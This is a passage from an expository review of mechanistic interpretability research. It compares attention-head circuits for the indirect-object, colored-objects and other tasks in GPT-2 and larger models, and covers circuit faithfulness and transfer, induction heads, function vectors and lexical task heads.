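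Other tasks provide a harder comparison, and Merullo and colleagues include two in an appendix. The greater-than task asks for a plausible end year after a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The other task asks for the capital of a country. Of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit, three also appear in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. Of the 16 in the capitals circuit, four appear in both. This seems far below 78%, but the fractions have different denominators, and half or more of the components in the two extra circuits are MLP blocks. The IOI and Colored Objects searches patched only attention heads, so they could not have found an MLP block to share. Counting heads alone raises the baseline:

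| Pair of tasks | Shared, of all components in the smaller circuit | Shared, of its attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than and IOI | 3 of 18 (17%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Greater-than and Colored Objects | 4 of 18 (22%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Capitals and either IOI or Colored Objects | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| IOI and Colored Objects | not comparable | 25 of 28 (89%) |

Nine randomly chosen heads would include about 0.7 heads from the IOI circuit on average, so even these dissimilar tasks share more heads than expected by chance. The IOI and Colored Objects circuits share far more, but the gap is smaller than the one between 17% and 78%. With so few heads, counting one more or one fewer changes the percentages by 11 to 14 points. Head 14.14, for example, counts toward the overlap with Colored Objects but not with IOI, although another appendix lists it among the IOI movers.

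The heads that recur across tasks have general functions. Three induction heads appear in the greater-than circuit, and the four heads that the capitals circuit shares are all mover heads. The same pattern appears in GPT-2 Small. Haklay and colleagues report that its greater-than circuit has eight heads, two of which (5.5 and 6.9) are induction heads in the IOI circuit. Li and Subramani found that circuits for unrelated tasks also overlap substantially in newer models.

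### Turning attention toward the answer or away from mistakes

The largest difference between the two circuits is in how they steer the mover heads. At the final position, content-gatherer heads attend mainly to the object in the question and the word "color". To test whether these heads determine which color the movers copy, Merullo and colleagues blocked their attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, removing nearly all of the model's advantage over random guessing (33%), which is only about 16 points. When they did the same to three randomly chosen heads in the same layers, accuracy averaged 49.9% over three draws.

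Blocking attention to the object's name alone had about the same effect, as did setting the heads' outputs to zero. Blocking attention to "color" did no harm, but other parts of the prompt, such as the solved example, also indicate that the answer should be a color. These results are good evidence that the heads carry the information about which object the question concerns. They are also evidence that the two tasks don't share a single procedure, because the IOI circuit does this step with other heads and in the opposite direction.

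The inhibition heads respond to the Colored Objects prompt but do not help the model solve it. They attend to the answer in the solved example and to all three colors in the test, without favoring the wrong colors. Patching them raised the logit difference by 1 to 3%, so they slightly hurt the model's performance. The negative mover head is nearly inactive. It puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which researchers often take as a sign of inactivity. It typically puts less than 5% on the colors.

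### Forcing four heads to attend to the wrong colors

If the inhibition heads can steer the mover heads in any task, they should help with the color task once they attend to the right places. To test this, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend, from the final position, only to the two wrong colors. For the question about the pencil, each head put half its attention on "black" and half on "yellow".

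| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

No answer that had been right became wrong. The combined intervention removed about seven-eighths of the errors.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. To set the attention, the researchers had to know which two of the three colors were wrong, and this identifies the right one. Under these conditions, any head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to would raise accuracy, whether or not it belongs to a circuit. The negative mover head works this way, and setting its attention alone fixed more than half of the errors. This shows that the head lowers the scores of colors as it does those of names, but not that GPT-2 has a method for deciding which colors' scores to lower.

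The changes in the mover heads are more informative. On the examples that the model had already answered correctly, their attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right color rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads, in layers 12 and 13, can affect where the movers in layers 14 to 18 attend, and the change matches the IOI circuit's prediction. The negative mover head cannot have caused this change because it is in layer 19. One inhibition head, 12.3, also lowers the logits of the words it attends to, but Merullo and colleagues found this effect too small to explain the gain in accuracy.

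They also checked whether the heads that gained most were the movers. They compared each head's gain in direct contribution to the right answer with its original direct effect in path patching, leaving out the four heads they had altered. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.69. This fits their account, but the test is weak. A head that barely affects the logits can gain little, so almost anything that helps the model choose the right color would probably produce a positive correlation.

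A better test would force other heads in layers 12 and 13 to attend to the wrong colors. Merullo and colleagues used random heads as a control for the content gatherers, but not for the inhibition heads. If heads with no role in either circuit shifted the mover heads' attention just as much, the effect would not be specific to the inhibition heads. Forcing the inhibition heads to attend to the right color would also help, since the mover heads should then attend to it less and accuracy should fall.

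Even without those controls, the intervention makes it likely that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works on colors as well as names, as one would expect if most of the signal is about position. But GPT-2 Medium does not use that connection on the colored objects task without the intervention. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the inhibition heads, in layers 12 and 13, may run before the content gatherers, in layers 11 to 13, have finished identifying the object. A larger model might finish this step earlier or have inhibition heads in deeper layers. If this explanation is right, the two tasks could share more of the procedure in a more capable model, but the experiment in GPT-2 Medium shows only that the components can work together.

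### What repetition explains

Duplicate-token and induction heads make up another large part of the overlap, perhaps only because both prompts repeat a word ("Robert" in one and "pencil" in the other). To test whether these heads depend on names, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most strongly from a token to its earlier copy, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most strongly to the token after that copy. In a similar test on GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found that many of the heads that mattered most at this stage of both tasks were strong duplicate-token or induction heads on random text.

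The choice of corrupted prompts also favors these heads. In Merullo and colleagues' illustrative example, Matthew gives the ring in the corrupted IOI prompt, so "Matthew" is now the repeated name. In Colored Objects, the question in the corrupted prompt is about another object, so a different object is repeated. In both cases, patching identifies heads whose output depends on which word occurs twice. A head that signals the position of a repetition will appear in both circuits if any later head uses that signal, even if the tasks have nothing else in common.

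Path patching shows that the inhibition heads in the indirect object task and the content gatherers in the colored objects task depend on the output of the heads that detect repeated words. Those heads compute the same function in both tasks, so they pass the role test, but the test cannot rule out that one narrow rule fires because the prompts look alike. One could change the prompt to ask for the color of "the thing you write with". The answer would still be blue, but "pencil" would no longer be repeated. If the model still answered above chance through the same movers, the copying step would not depend on the repetition. If it fell to chance, the tasks would share a rule about repeated words at this stage. This experiment would probably need a better model, since GPT-2 Medium is already weak on the original question.

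The mover heads are the strongest evidence for reuse. They do the same thing with names and colors, and some of them also act on the capitals task, where they attend to the name of a country and promote its capital. "Copying" is therefore too narrow a description of what they do. Earlier MLP blocks have probably already added information about the capital to the residual stream at the country's position, and the heads pass it on. The heads seem to be shared by tasks whose answer can be read from an earlier position. They do use the same procedure across these tasks, but finding a mover head in a new circuit would show little more than that the answer comes from earlier in the text.

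A head that plays the same role in two tasks can also have behaviors that appear in only one. Merullo and colleagues found that head 19.15, a mover head in both tasks, is oversensitive to the word "brown". In the colored objects task, it often copies "brown" when that is not the answer, sometimes even from the solved example in the prompt, and it causes a large share of the model's errors. The indirect object task could not have revealed this because its candidate answers are names.

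The heads also may not fall cleanly into types. Haklay and colleagues tested published groupings by swapping weights between heads. If two heads do the same job, exchanging the weights that determine where they attend, or the weights that determine what they write, should barely change the model's predictions. They summarized the results with a silhouette score, which is 1 if every head is much closer to its own group than to any other and about 0 if the groups overlap. The grouping of heads for IOI in GPT-2 Small scored 0.21, and the one for Colored Objects scored only 0.02, the lowest of the five tasks they tested this way. Random groupings scored −0.28 on both, so the Colored Objects grouping is better than chance, but by this measure its movers, gatherers and duplicate-token heads are not clearly separate types.

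### Larger GPT-2 models and the choice of task

Merullo and colleagues also searched GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL for heads that act directly on the logits, and listed the ten most important for each task. The two tasks' lists share five heads in GPT-2 Large, all of them movers, and none in GPT-2 XL. This was only the first stage of the search, so the results don't show whether the two tasks share duplicate-token heads in these models.

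Merullo and colleagues also checked how the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL behave on Colored Objects. Four act as movers on both tasks and one as a negative mover on both, but none is among the ten most important heads for Colored Objects. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to reach the same result, so two tasks are less likely to depend on the same heads. The shared movers are consistent with movers having a general function, but the lack of overlap among the most important heads suggests that the 78% overlap may be specific to a model with only 384 heads.

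The researchers already knew the Colored Objects task from earlier work, and they chose it because picking one answer from among distractors seemed similar to what the IOI circuit does. This was a reasonable way to test a prediction, and the prediction partly came true, but it means that 78% is not an estimate of how much two ordinary tasks share. The researchers also say they could not confirm how general the circuit is beyond the tasks they studied. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly treats their result as evidence that reuse can occur, and warns against presuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

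## The indirect-object circuit when the prompt changes

Comparing the circuits for indirect objects and colored objects makes sense only if each task has one circuit and researchers know what it does. Wang and colleagues used sentences from a small set of templates to find the indirect-object circuit and infer its algorithm (list the names, remove the repeated one, copy the one that is left). If a small change to the prompt brings in other components, or if the same components turn out to follow a different rule, the overlap between two tasks depends on which prompts the researchers chose for each.

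### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which the algorithm cannot give the right answer. They started from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their DoubleIO variant inserts "Mary was happy." before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. TripleIO also inserts "Mary sat on a bench.", so Mary occurs three times. The right answer is still "Mary" in both variants, but a procedure that removes every repeated name has nothing left to copy in either, and one that removes the most frequent name would answer "John" on TripleIO.

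They generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the logit difference in GPT-2 Small and in the 26-head circuit on its own:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model does worse on the new prompts but usually still gets them right. At a logit difference of 2.12, the right name has about 89% of the two names' combined probability, and at 1.23 it has about 77%. Wang and colleagues had already seen a drop on similar prompts, but they tested only the full model. The circuit should have failed on both variants, yet its score barely changes, and on TripleIO it is more than two and a half times the model's. Because the circuit does the task so much better than the model, it does not explain how the model does it.

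### How isolating the circuit gives away the answer

Nainani and colleagues traced the mismatch to the evaluation itself. They call the effect S2 hacking, after the usual label for the second mention of the subject, here the second "John". The evaluation replaces every path outside the circuit with averages, and each path starts from a particular word. On the original prompts only the second "John" repeats an earlier name, so the search kept the paths from that word into the heads that detect repetition. It dropped the paths from the other words because they hardly affected the output. On DoubleIO, those omissions have the following consequences:

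1. In the full model, duplicate-token head 3.0 responds about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, averages have replaced the path from the second "Mary", so the head responds mainly to "John".
2. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 depend on this signal. They also treat the two names about equally in the full model and favor "John" in the circuit.
3. Inhibition head 8.6, at the final "to", splits its attention about evenly between the two repeated names in the full model. In the circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary".
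4. The mover heads, which the inhibition heads now steer away from "John" alone, copy "Mary".

The prompts are hard because Mary is also a repeated name. The averages erase that information, which is also why the circuit's logit difference stays close to 3 however often Mary appears. The original prompts have no second repeated name, so the effect cannot appear there.

The full model does not have this help, but its inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mainly to the second "John", and head 8.10 has a weaker tendency to do so. These heads probably explain why GPT-2 Small still prefers "Mary", though by a smaller margin than before.

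### The same heads, under a description that fails

Next, Nainani and colleagues looked for the circuits that the model does use on the new prompts, first by restoring paths that the original circuit leaves out. For DoubleIO, restoring the paths from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the model. This took ten edges, two for each of five heads (three duplicate-token heads and two previous-token heads). Restoring paths from the first "Mary" made little difference. TripleIO needed ten more edges, from the third "Mary". They then repeated the path-patching search backward from the logits and found the original circuit's heads at every stage.

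| | Original | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Edges in the circuit | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Heads shared with the original circuit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Edges shared with the original circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.12 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Faithfulness | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The extra edges carry the signal that "Mary" is a repeat, which causes the inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the right answer. Including these edges therefore makes the circuit worse at the task but brings its behavior closer to the full model's.

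The complete overlap in heads is limited evidence of reuse, because the variants keep the original sentences, names and answers and add only a few words. The search also includes a head only if its effect stands out, and the new circuits leave about a quarter of the model's logit difference unexplained, compared with a tenth for the original. The search may therefore have missed weaker heads that matter only on the new prompts.

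Still, the claim that these heads do the task held when the prompt changed. The claim that they do it by removing repeated names failed, because the model answers correctly on prompts where that rule gives no answer. A better description might be that every repeated name gets a signal, and the inhibition heads weigh these signals against each other and suppress the name they weigh more heavily. In terms of the four tests, the heads passed the role test, but the changed-input test refuted the algorithm that researchers had attributed to them.

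It is unclear what decides the contest. Both the model and the new DoubleIO circuit do better when the right name comes first in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues point to previous-token head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name comes first. The direction of the effect is puzzling, because in the original circuit head 2.2 helps the induction heads mark a name as repeated. More attention to the first name should therefore make that name easier to suppress, and the model should do worse when it is the right answer. Nainani and colleagues support the head's role with attention patterns and effect sizes, and leave a closer study of the mechanism to later work.

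### A separate circuit for each prompt

Name order also matters on ordinary IOI prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced one circuit per prompt instead of one for the whole task. Their method, ACC++, needs a single run of the model and no corrupted prompt. It starts from the components that directly raise the right name's score and works out why each attention head attends where it does. A head's score for attending to a word is a sum of many small terms, each from one earlier component writing along one direction that the head reads. ACC++ removes the most influential terms until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed terms, called signals, become the edges of the circuit, and the procedure then repeats for the heads that wrote them.

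The prompts came in two name orders and 15 wordings, and Franco and colleagues kept only those the model got right. They measured the Jaccard distance between every pair of circuits, counting two edges as the same only if they used the same direction, and grouped the circuits by similarity. The circuits of GPT-2 Small split cleanly into two families, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. The circuits of Pythia-160m formed a larger number of small families that followed the wording.

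In GPT-2 Small, the two prompt families reuse many signals, but mover head 9.9 receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name comes second. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that an AI model described as marking the second item in a parallel pair. Inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and this match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name comes first, so the second-item signal cannot identify it, and the circuit relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure.

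The split into families is based on measured signals and is better supported than the descriptions of what the signals mean. For each signal, a language model proposed a description from 40 passages where the signal was strong. A second model judged whether the description fitted 20 of those passages better than 20 random ones. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of signals passed a significance test, compared with 50% in Pythia-160m and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The judge's median accuracy in GPT-2 Small was 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The passages used for the "second item" label are mostly code and formulas with pairs such as x and y, so the signal does not seem to be about names. This fits the earlier finding that the inhibition heads pass on a name's position more than its identity.

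Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuit from one name order works on the other. The two families of circuits may therefore be two ways of finding the right name, or one way that uses different directions because the names appear in different places.

### Circuits that work on some versions of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran that kind of test on GPT-2 Small and two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and the completion of repeated sequences. The IOI variants included prompts with three people instead of two, and prompts with single letters in place of names. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in each box, and the model predicts the contents of one box.

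For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit, and measured its faithfulness on 200 new prompts. They then ran each circuit on the other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit's faithfulness was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than the variation between samples of test prompts.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
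|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transfer both ways. One-way transfer may only mean that the harder variant needs everything the easier one needs and something more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the circuit for adding three numbers also covered sums of two numbers, but the circuit for adding two did not cover sums of three. The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms, and four of them are IOI pairs, spread over all three models. However, the threshold for failure allows for noise in the test prompts but not in the circuit search, which can return noticeably different circuits when researchers resample the data.

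Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction, and slightly lower, at 0.45, for pairs that did not transfer in either direction.

Rai and colleagues also showed that the standard search hides such differences. When they mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal parts, the search returned one circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Circuits found separately for each task scored 0.92 on addition and 0.60 on entity binding, but the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A high faithfulness score therefore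 does not show whether a circuit is one mechanism or two that the search has merged.

Their remedy is to score every edge on every prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each group. On the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, this recovered the variants well without using the variant labels. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, the circuits for the groups also worked on clearly different variants, while random splits produced some boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones, so the method confirms the sharpest differences but provides little evidence about subtler ones.

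### Different edges for the same copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared copying circuits for rare and common tokens, and found that circuits for the same kind of token differed almost as much as circuits for different kinds. In Pythia-160m, the average edge overlap was 0.59 between two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.56 between two from different bands. In the largest of the five models, with 1.4 billion parameters, the averages were 0.39 and 0.37. The difference between the two averages was statistically reliable in all five models but never exceeded 0.032.

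The edges found in only one band's circuits were not specialized either. Only 1–2% of them recurred in all three runs. When the researchers added a band's own edges to the core that all conditions shared, the accuracy gain on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on that band. When they swapped internal activations between bands, the output of the four larger models followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

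The test would probably have caught a real difference, as it did in the small transformers they trained on two rules. In those models, circuits for the same rule overlapped at 0.79 and circuits for different rules at 0.21, close to the 0.14 expected from circuit size alone. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Their circuits also transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rare tokens reached 92% accuracy on common tokens, while circuits for common tokens reached 72% on rare ones. The search had kept more edges for rare tokens, including most of those it kept for common ones, so a difference in circuit size can look like a difference in mechanism. Size cannot explain the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found, because they kept every circuit at 5% of the model's edges.

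These results don't contradict the existence of families of IOI circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not distinguish edges by their starting position in the prompt or the direction they use inside a component, and did not look for specialization at those levels. The extra edges in the DoubleIO circuit differ from the original ones only in position, and the two families in GPT-2 Small differ partly in direction. Also, changing frequency keeps the prompt's structure the same, while changing name order changes which positions the model has to attend to.

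### Prompts the model gets wrong

Most of these experiments score a circuit by its average performance, which mostly reflects prompts that the model gets right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checked whether circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The paper scored the manual circuit and three kinds of automatically found circuit on all 884 errors and on a sample of 10,000 prompts that the model got right.

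When everything outside the circuit was replaced with averages, all four circuits made the same choice as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right. On the prompts it got wrong, the manual circuit agreed with it 15.2% of the time, ACDC's circuit 11.8%, one from a method called Edge Pruning 11.4%, and a much larger EAP-IG circuit 41.7%. Since there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that disagreed with the model on these prompts gave the right answer. The manual circuit did so on about 85% of them, even though its faithfulness by the usual measure was 0.96.

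The gap depends on the ablation method. When activations from another prompt were used instead of averages, the manual circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on the other prompts fell to 91.2%. The model's uncertainty doesn't fully explain the gap, which remained in every IOI setting after Zhang and colleagues matched errors with correct answers on which the model was equally unsure. Results vary on other tasks. On the Python documentation task, an EAP-IG circuit agreed with the model slightly more often when the model was wrong than when it was right.

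To find what the manual circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues added heads to it one position at a time, choosing those that helped it reproduce the model's errors without spoiling correct answers. This added 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on the other prompts fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, so most of the gain came from the choice of heads and some from having more heads.

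The added heads act mostly through parts that were already in the circuit. Feeding the inhibition heads' altered output into the original circuit's mover heads was enough to produce the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. The alteration comes partly from the word for the object being given, which should not affect who receives it. When the researchers replaced only what the added heads had read from that word with what they read from "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the swap, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared.

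This resembles S2 hacking. In both cases the circuit contains the right heads, but when it is isolated, those heads don't get some of the inputs they receive in the full model, and without those inputs the circuit makes fewer mistakes.

### Comparing tasks that each vary

The overlap between variants of one task is the baseline for judging the overlap between two tasks. For edges, this baseline was only about 0.5 across the variants that Rai and colleagues tested. It can be far higher for heads, since all 26 recurred in the IOI variants. A high overlap in heads is therefore easy to reach and is weak evidence that the heads receive the same signals.

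Pooling prompts can also distort the comparison. Suppose task A has two kinds of prompt whose circuits have 20 edges each and none in common, and task B uses the same 20 edges as the first kind. A search on all of task A's prompts returns 40 edges, 20 of them shared with B, for a Jaccard index of 0.5. B shares all its edges with the first kind of prompt and none with the second, but an index of 0.5 looks like partial reuse of one mechanism. Researchers would see the difference between the two kinds only if they found a circuit for each and ran it on the other prompts.

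The 78% overlap between the indirect-object and colored-objects circuits has not been tested in this way. Merullo and colleagues used a single format for the colored-objects questions, and nobody has reported how much that circuit changes if, for instance, the table holds four objects or the question comes before the list. Errors also matter more for the colored-objects task. GPT-2 Small gets fewer than 1% of IOI prompts wrong, but GPT-2 Medium gets half of the colored-objects prompts wrong, so a circuit that explains only its correct answers would leave out its behavior on half the prompts.

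## Heads that copy patterns and heads that name the task

The heads that recur across the GPT-2 circuits mostly have general functions, such as copying a word or detecting a repetition. Induction heads, the best understood of these, work on any sequence that has appeared earlier in the prompt. Other heads carry information about which task the prompt poses.

### Continuing a sequence seen before

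Researchers first described induction heads in small transformers with two layers and no MLP blocks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then argued that these heads also matter in large models. The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, illustrates it with the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token and the model should predict C:

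1. A head in an earlier layer attends one position back from every token. At C, it adds to the residual stream the information that the previous token was B.
2. At the second B, the induction head's query matches positions whose previous token was B. C is such a position, so the head attends to it.
3. The induction head raises the score of the token it attends to, which is C.

None of the steps depends on what A, B and C are, which is why many of the induction heads in the GPT-2 circuits also work on random tokens shown twice. Nothing the model learned in training can predict the next token of a random sequence, so it can get the second copy right only by looking back at the first. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens and gives each head an induction score, the average attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed its first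 occurrence. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, for example, the score includes the attention from the second A to the first B and from the second B to the first C. A high score is good evidence that a head's rule does not depend on content, since a rule specific to names or colors would not apply to random tokens.

The score measures only where a head attends. In the IOI circuit, heads with this attention pattern pass on a signal about position rather than making the next word more likely. The highest-scoring heads also don't account for all of a model's copying. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that replacing the outputs of each model's five strongest induction heads with their averages destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain in prediction on repeated random blocks, depending on the model. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the paper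 also measured the loss from removing only the rest of the larger group of heads to which they belong. This loss and the loss from removing the five heads added up to well over the loss from removing the whole group. That would be expected if the two parts work in sequence, since disabling either one stops the same process.

### From copying to learning from examples

Language models can pick up a task from the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For instance, a model can continue "France: Paris; Chile: Santiago; Egypt:" with "Cairo". Literal copying cannot produce this answer, because "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues nevertheless argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in general. They defined these heads by their copying behavior, because tracing the mechanism through the weights is much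 harder in models with MLP blocks. They then tried to show that the same heads do more than copy. The causal evidence is clearest in small models without MLP blocks, where removing induction heads impairs in-context learning. These heads also emerge abruptly during training, at the same time as in-context learning improves sharply.

A rival account gives the main role to heads that carry a compact representation of the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, find these heads as follows:

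1. Run many prompts that contain examples of a task, such as countries and their capitals. For each head, average its output at the final token over the prompts that the model gets right.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Repeat for every head.
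4. Select the heads with the largest effects across all tasks, and add up their average outputs for one task.

A task's function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a short list of attention heads on prompts for that task. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model can make the model do the task on a prompt with no examples. This is a form of component reuse, since the same heads serve dozens of tasks and only the vector they write changes. However, researchers select the heads by their average effect over all tasks, so the list favors heads that are useful for many of them.

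The heads behind function vectors attend mainly to the answers in the examples. An induction head would do the same in the prompt about capitals, because the final colon matches the earlier colons, which were followed by "Paris" and "Santiago". Todd and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each head in the language model GPT-J shows the induction pattern on random repeated tokens. Some of the heads with large effects did not show it, so an attention pattern that looks like induction on a prompt with examples may come from a different mechanism.

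Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in models including GPT-2 and Pythia and described the kinds as "distinct but correlated". They found that function-vector heads are mainly responsible for accuracy on prompts with a few examples. However, the relative importance of the two kinds depends on what one measures. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with two variants, one grown deeper during training and one that reuses some of its layers. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt learning from a few examples more than removing induction heads did. On ordinary text, the damage from removing function-vector heads leveled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position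 and, in the two variants, eventually became larger. This makes sense if later tokens have more earlier passages to match, whereas the model needs to identify the task only once.

### Examples and instructions

If function vectors represent the task itself, the same heads should produce them when a prompt describes the task instead of giving examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this on about 50 simple datasets. They had a large model write instructions for each task, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and kept the five that worked best. In place of shuffled examples, they used text that conveys nothing about the task: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts with neither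 instructions nor examples from below 20% to above 50%.

However, the vectors came from mostly different heads. The 20 most important heads for examples and the 20 most important for instructions shared seven heads in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average. Four is about ten times as many, but it gives a Jaccard index of only 0.11.

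Comparing fixed-length lists of top heads probably understates the overlap. The top heads for instructions had much smaller effects than the top heads for examples, so following an instruction seems to depend on more heads. A list of 20 then covers less of the mechanism, and small differences in measured effect determine which heads are on it.

Davidson and colleagues also combined the heads identified with one kind of prompt with activations recorded on the other. In most settings, accuracy fell less when they used instruction heads with activations from examples than when they used example heads with activations from instructions. With unrelated heads, accuracy fell to the baseline or below, so the difference does not arise with just any 20 heads. Models seem to follow instructions using heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples contribute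 less to following instructions.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which could mean that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger push in the same direction. Davidson and colleagues also say they cannot rule out a common task representation that their method fails to detect.

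### Heads whose output names the task

Yang, Li and colleagues found such a representation while looking for something else (*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, ICML 2026). They studied 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, a product's maker, or a word's opposite or French translation. The detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

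Yang and colleagues decoded what a head writes instead of measuring its effect on the answer. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from vectors to token scores directly to a single head's output and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Some heads write candidate answers, such as "Tokyo". Others, which Yang and colleagues call lexical task heads, write words that describe the task. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", one such head's top tokens were "cities", "towns" and the Chinese word for city.

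To identify the heads that name the task, the researchers wrote a list of descriptive words for each task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. A head counts as naming the task on a prompt if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on the list, and for a style of prompt if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. These criteria are loose, and stricter ones find fewer heads. The word lists also depend on judgment, but lists produced by three newer language models picked out comparable heads.

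For each task, Yang and colleagues compared the heads found using prompts that gave instructions and prompts that gave examples, including only prompts that the model answered correctly. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads appeared in both sets. Similar tasks shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks, such as translation, often used different ones.

The 73% does not contradict the much lower overlap for function vectors, because the two studies selected heads in different ways:

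| | Function-vector heads | Lexical task heads |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Effect on the probability of the right answer | Words decoded from the head's output |
| Selected for | All tasks together | Each task separately |
| Number of heads | 20 | However many meet the criterion |
| Overlap between examples and instructions | 4 or 7 of 20 | 73% on average |

When Yang and colleagues extracted the usual 20 function-vector heads from the same model, the two sets had few heads in common. A model therefore seems to represent a task in at least two ways, only one of which depends heavily on how the prompt presents the task.

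The two styles agree partly because a head enters the set only if it writes words from the task's list, so any head in both sets must write similar words in both. Patching provides independent evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged each lexical task head's output over many prompts for a task, multiplied it by a scaling factor and pasted it into a prompt that contained only the subject, such as "Japan:". Averaging removes the answer to any particular question and keeps what the prompts have in common. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects. Patching recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so these heads are an important part of the mechanism for some tasks and a minor part for others.

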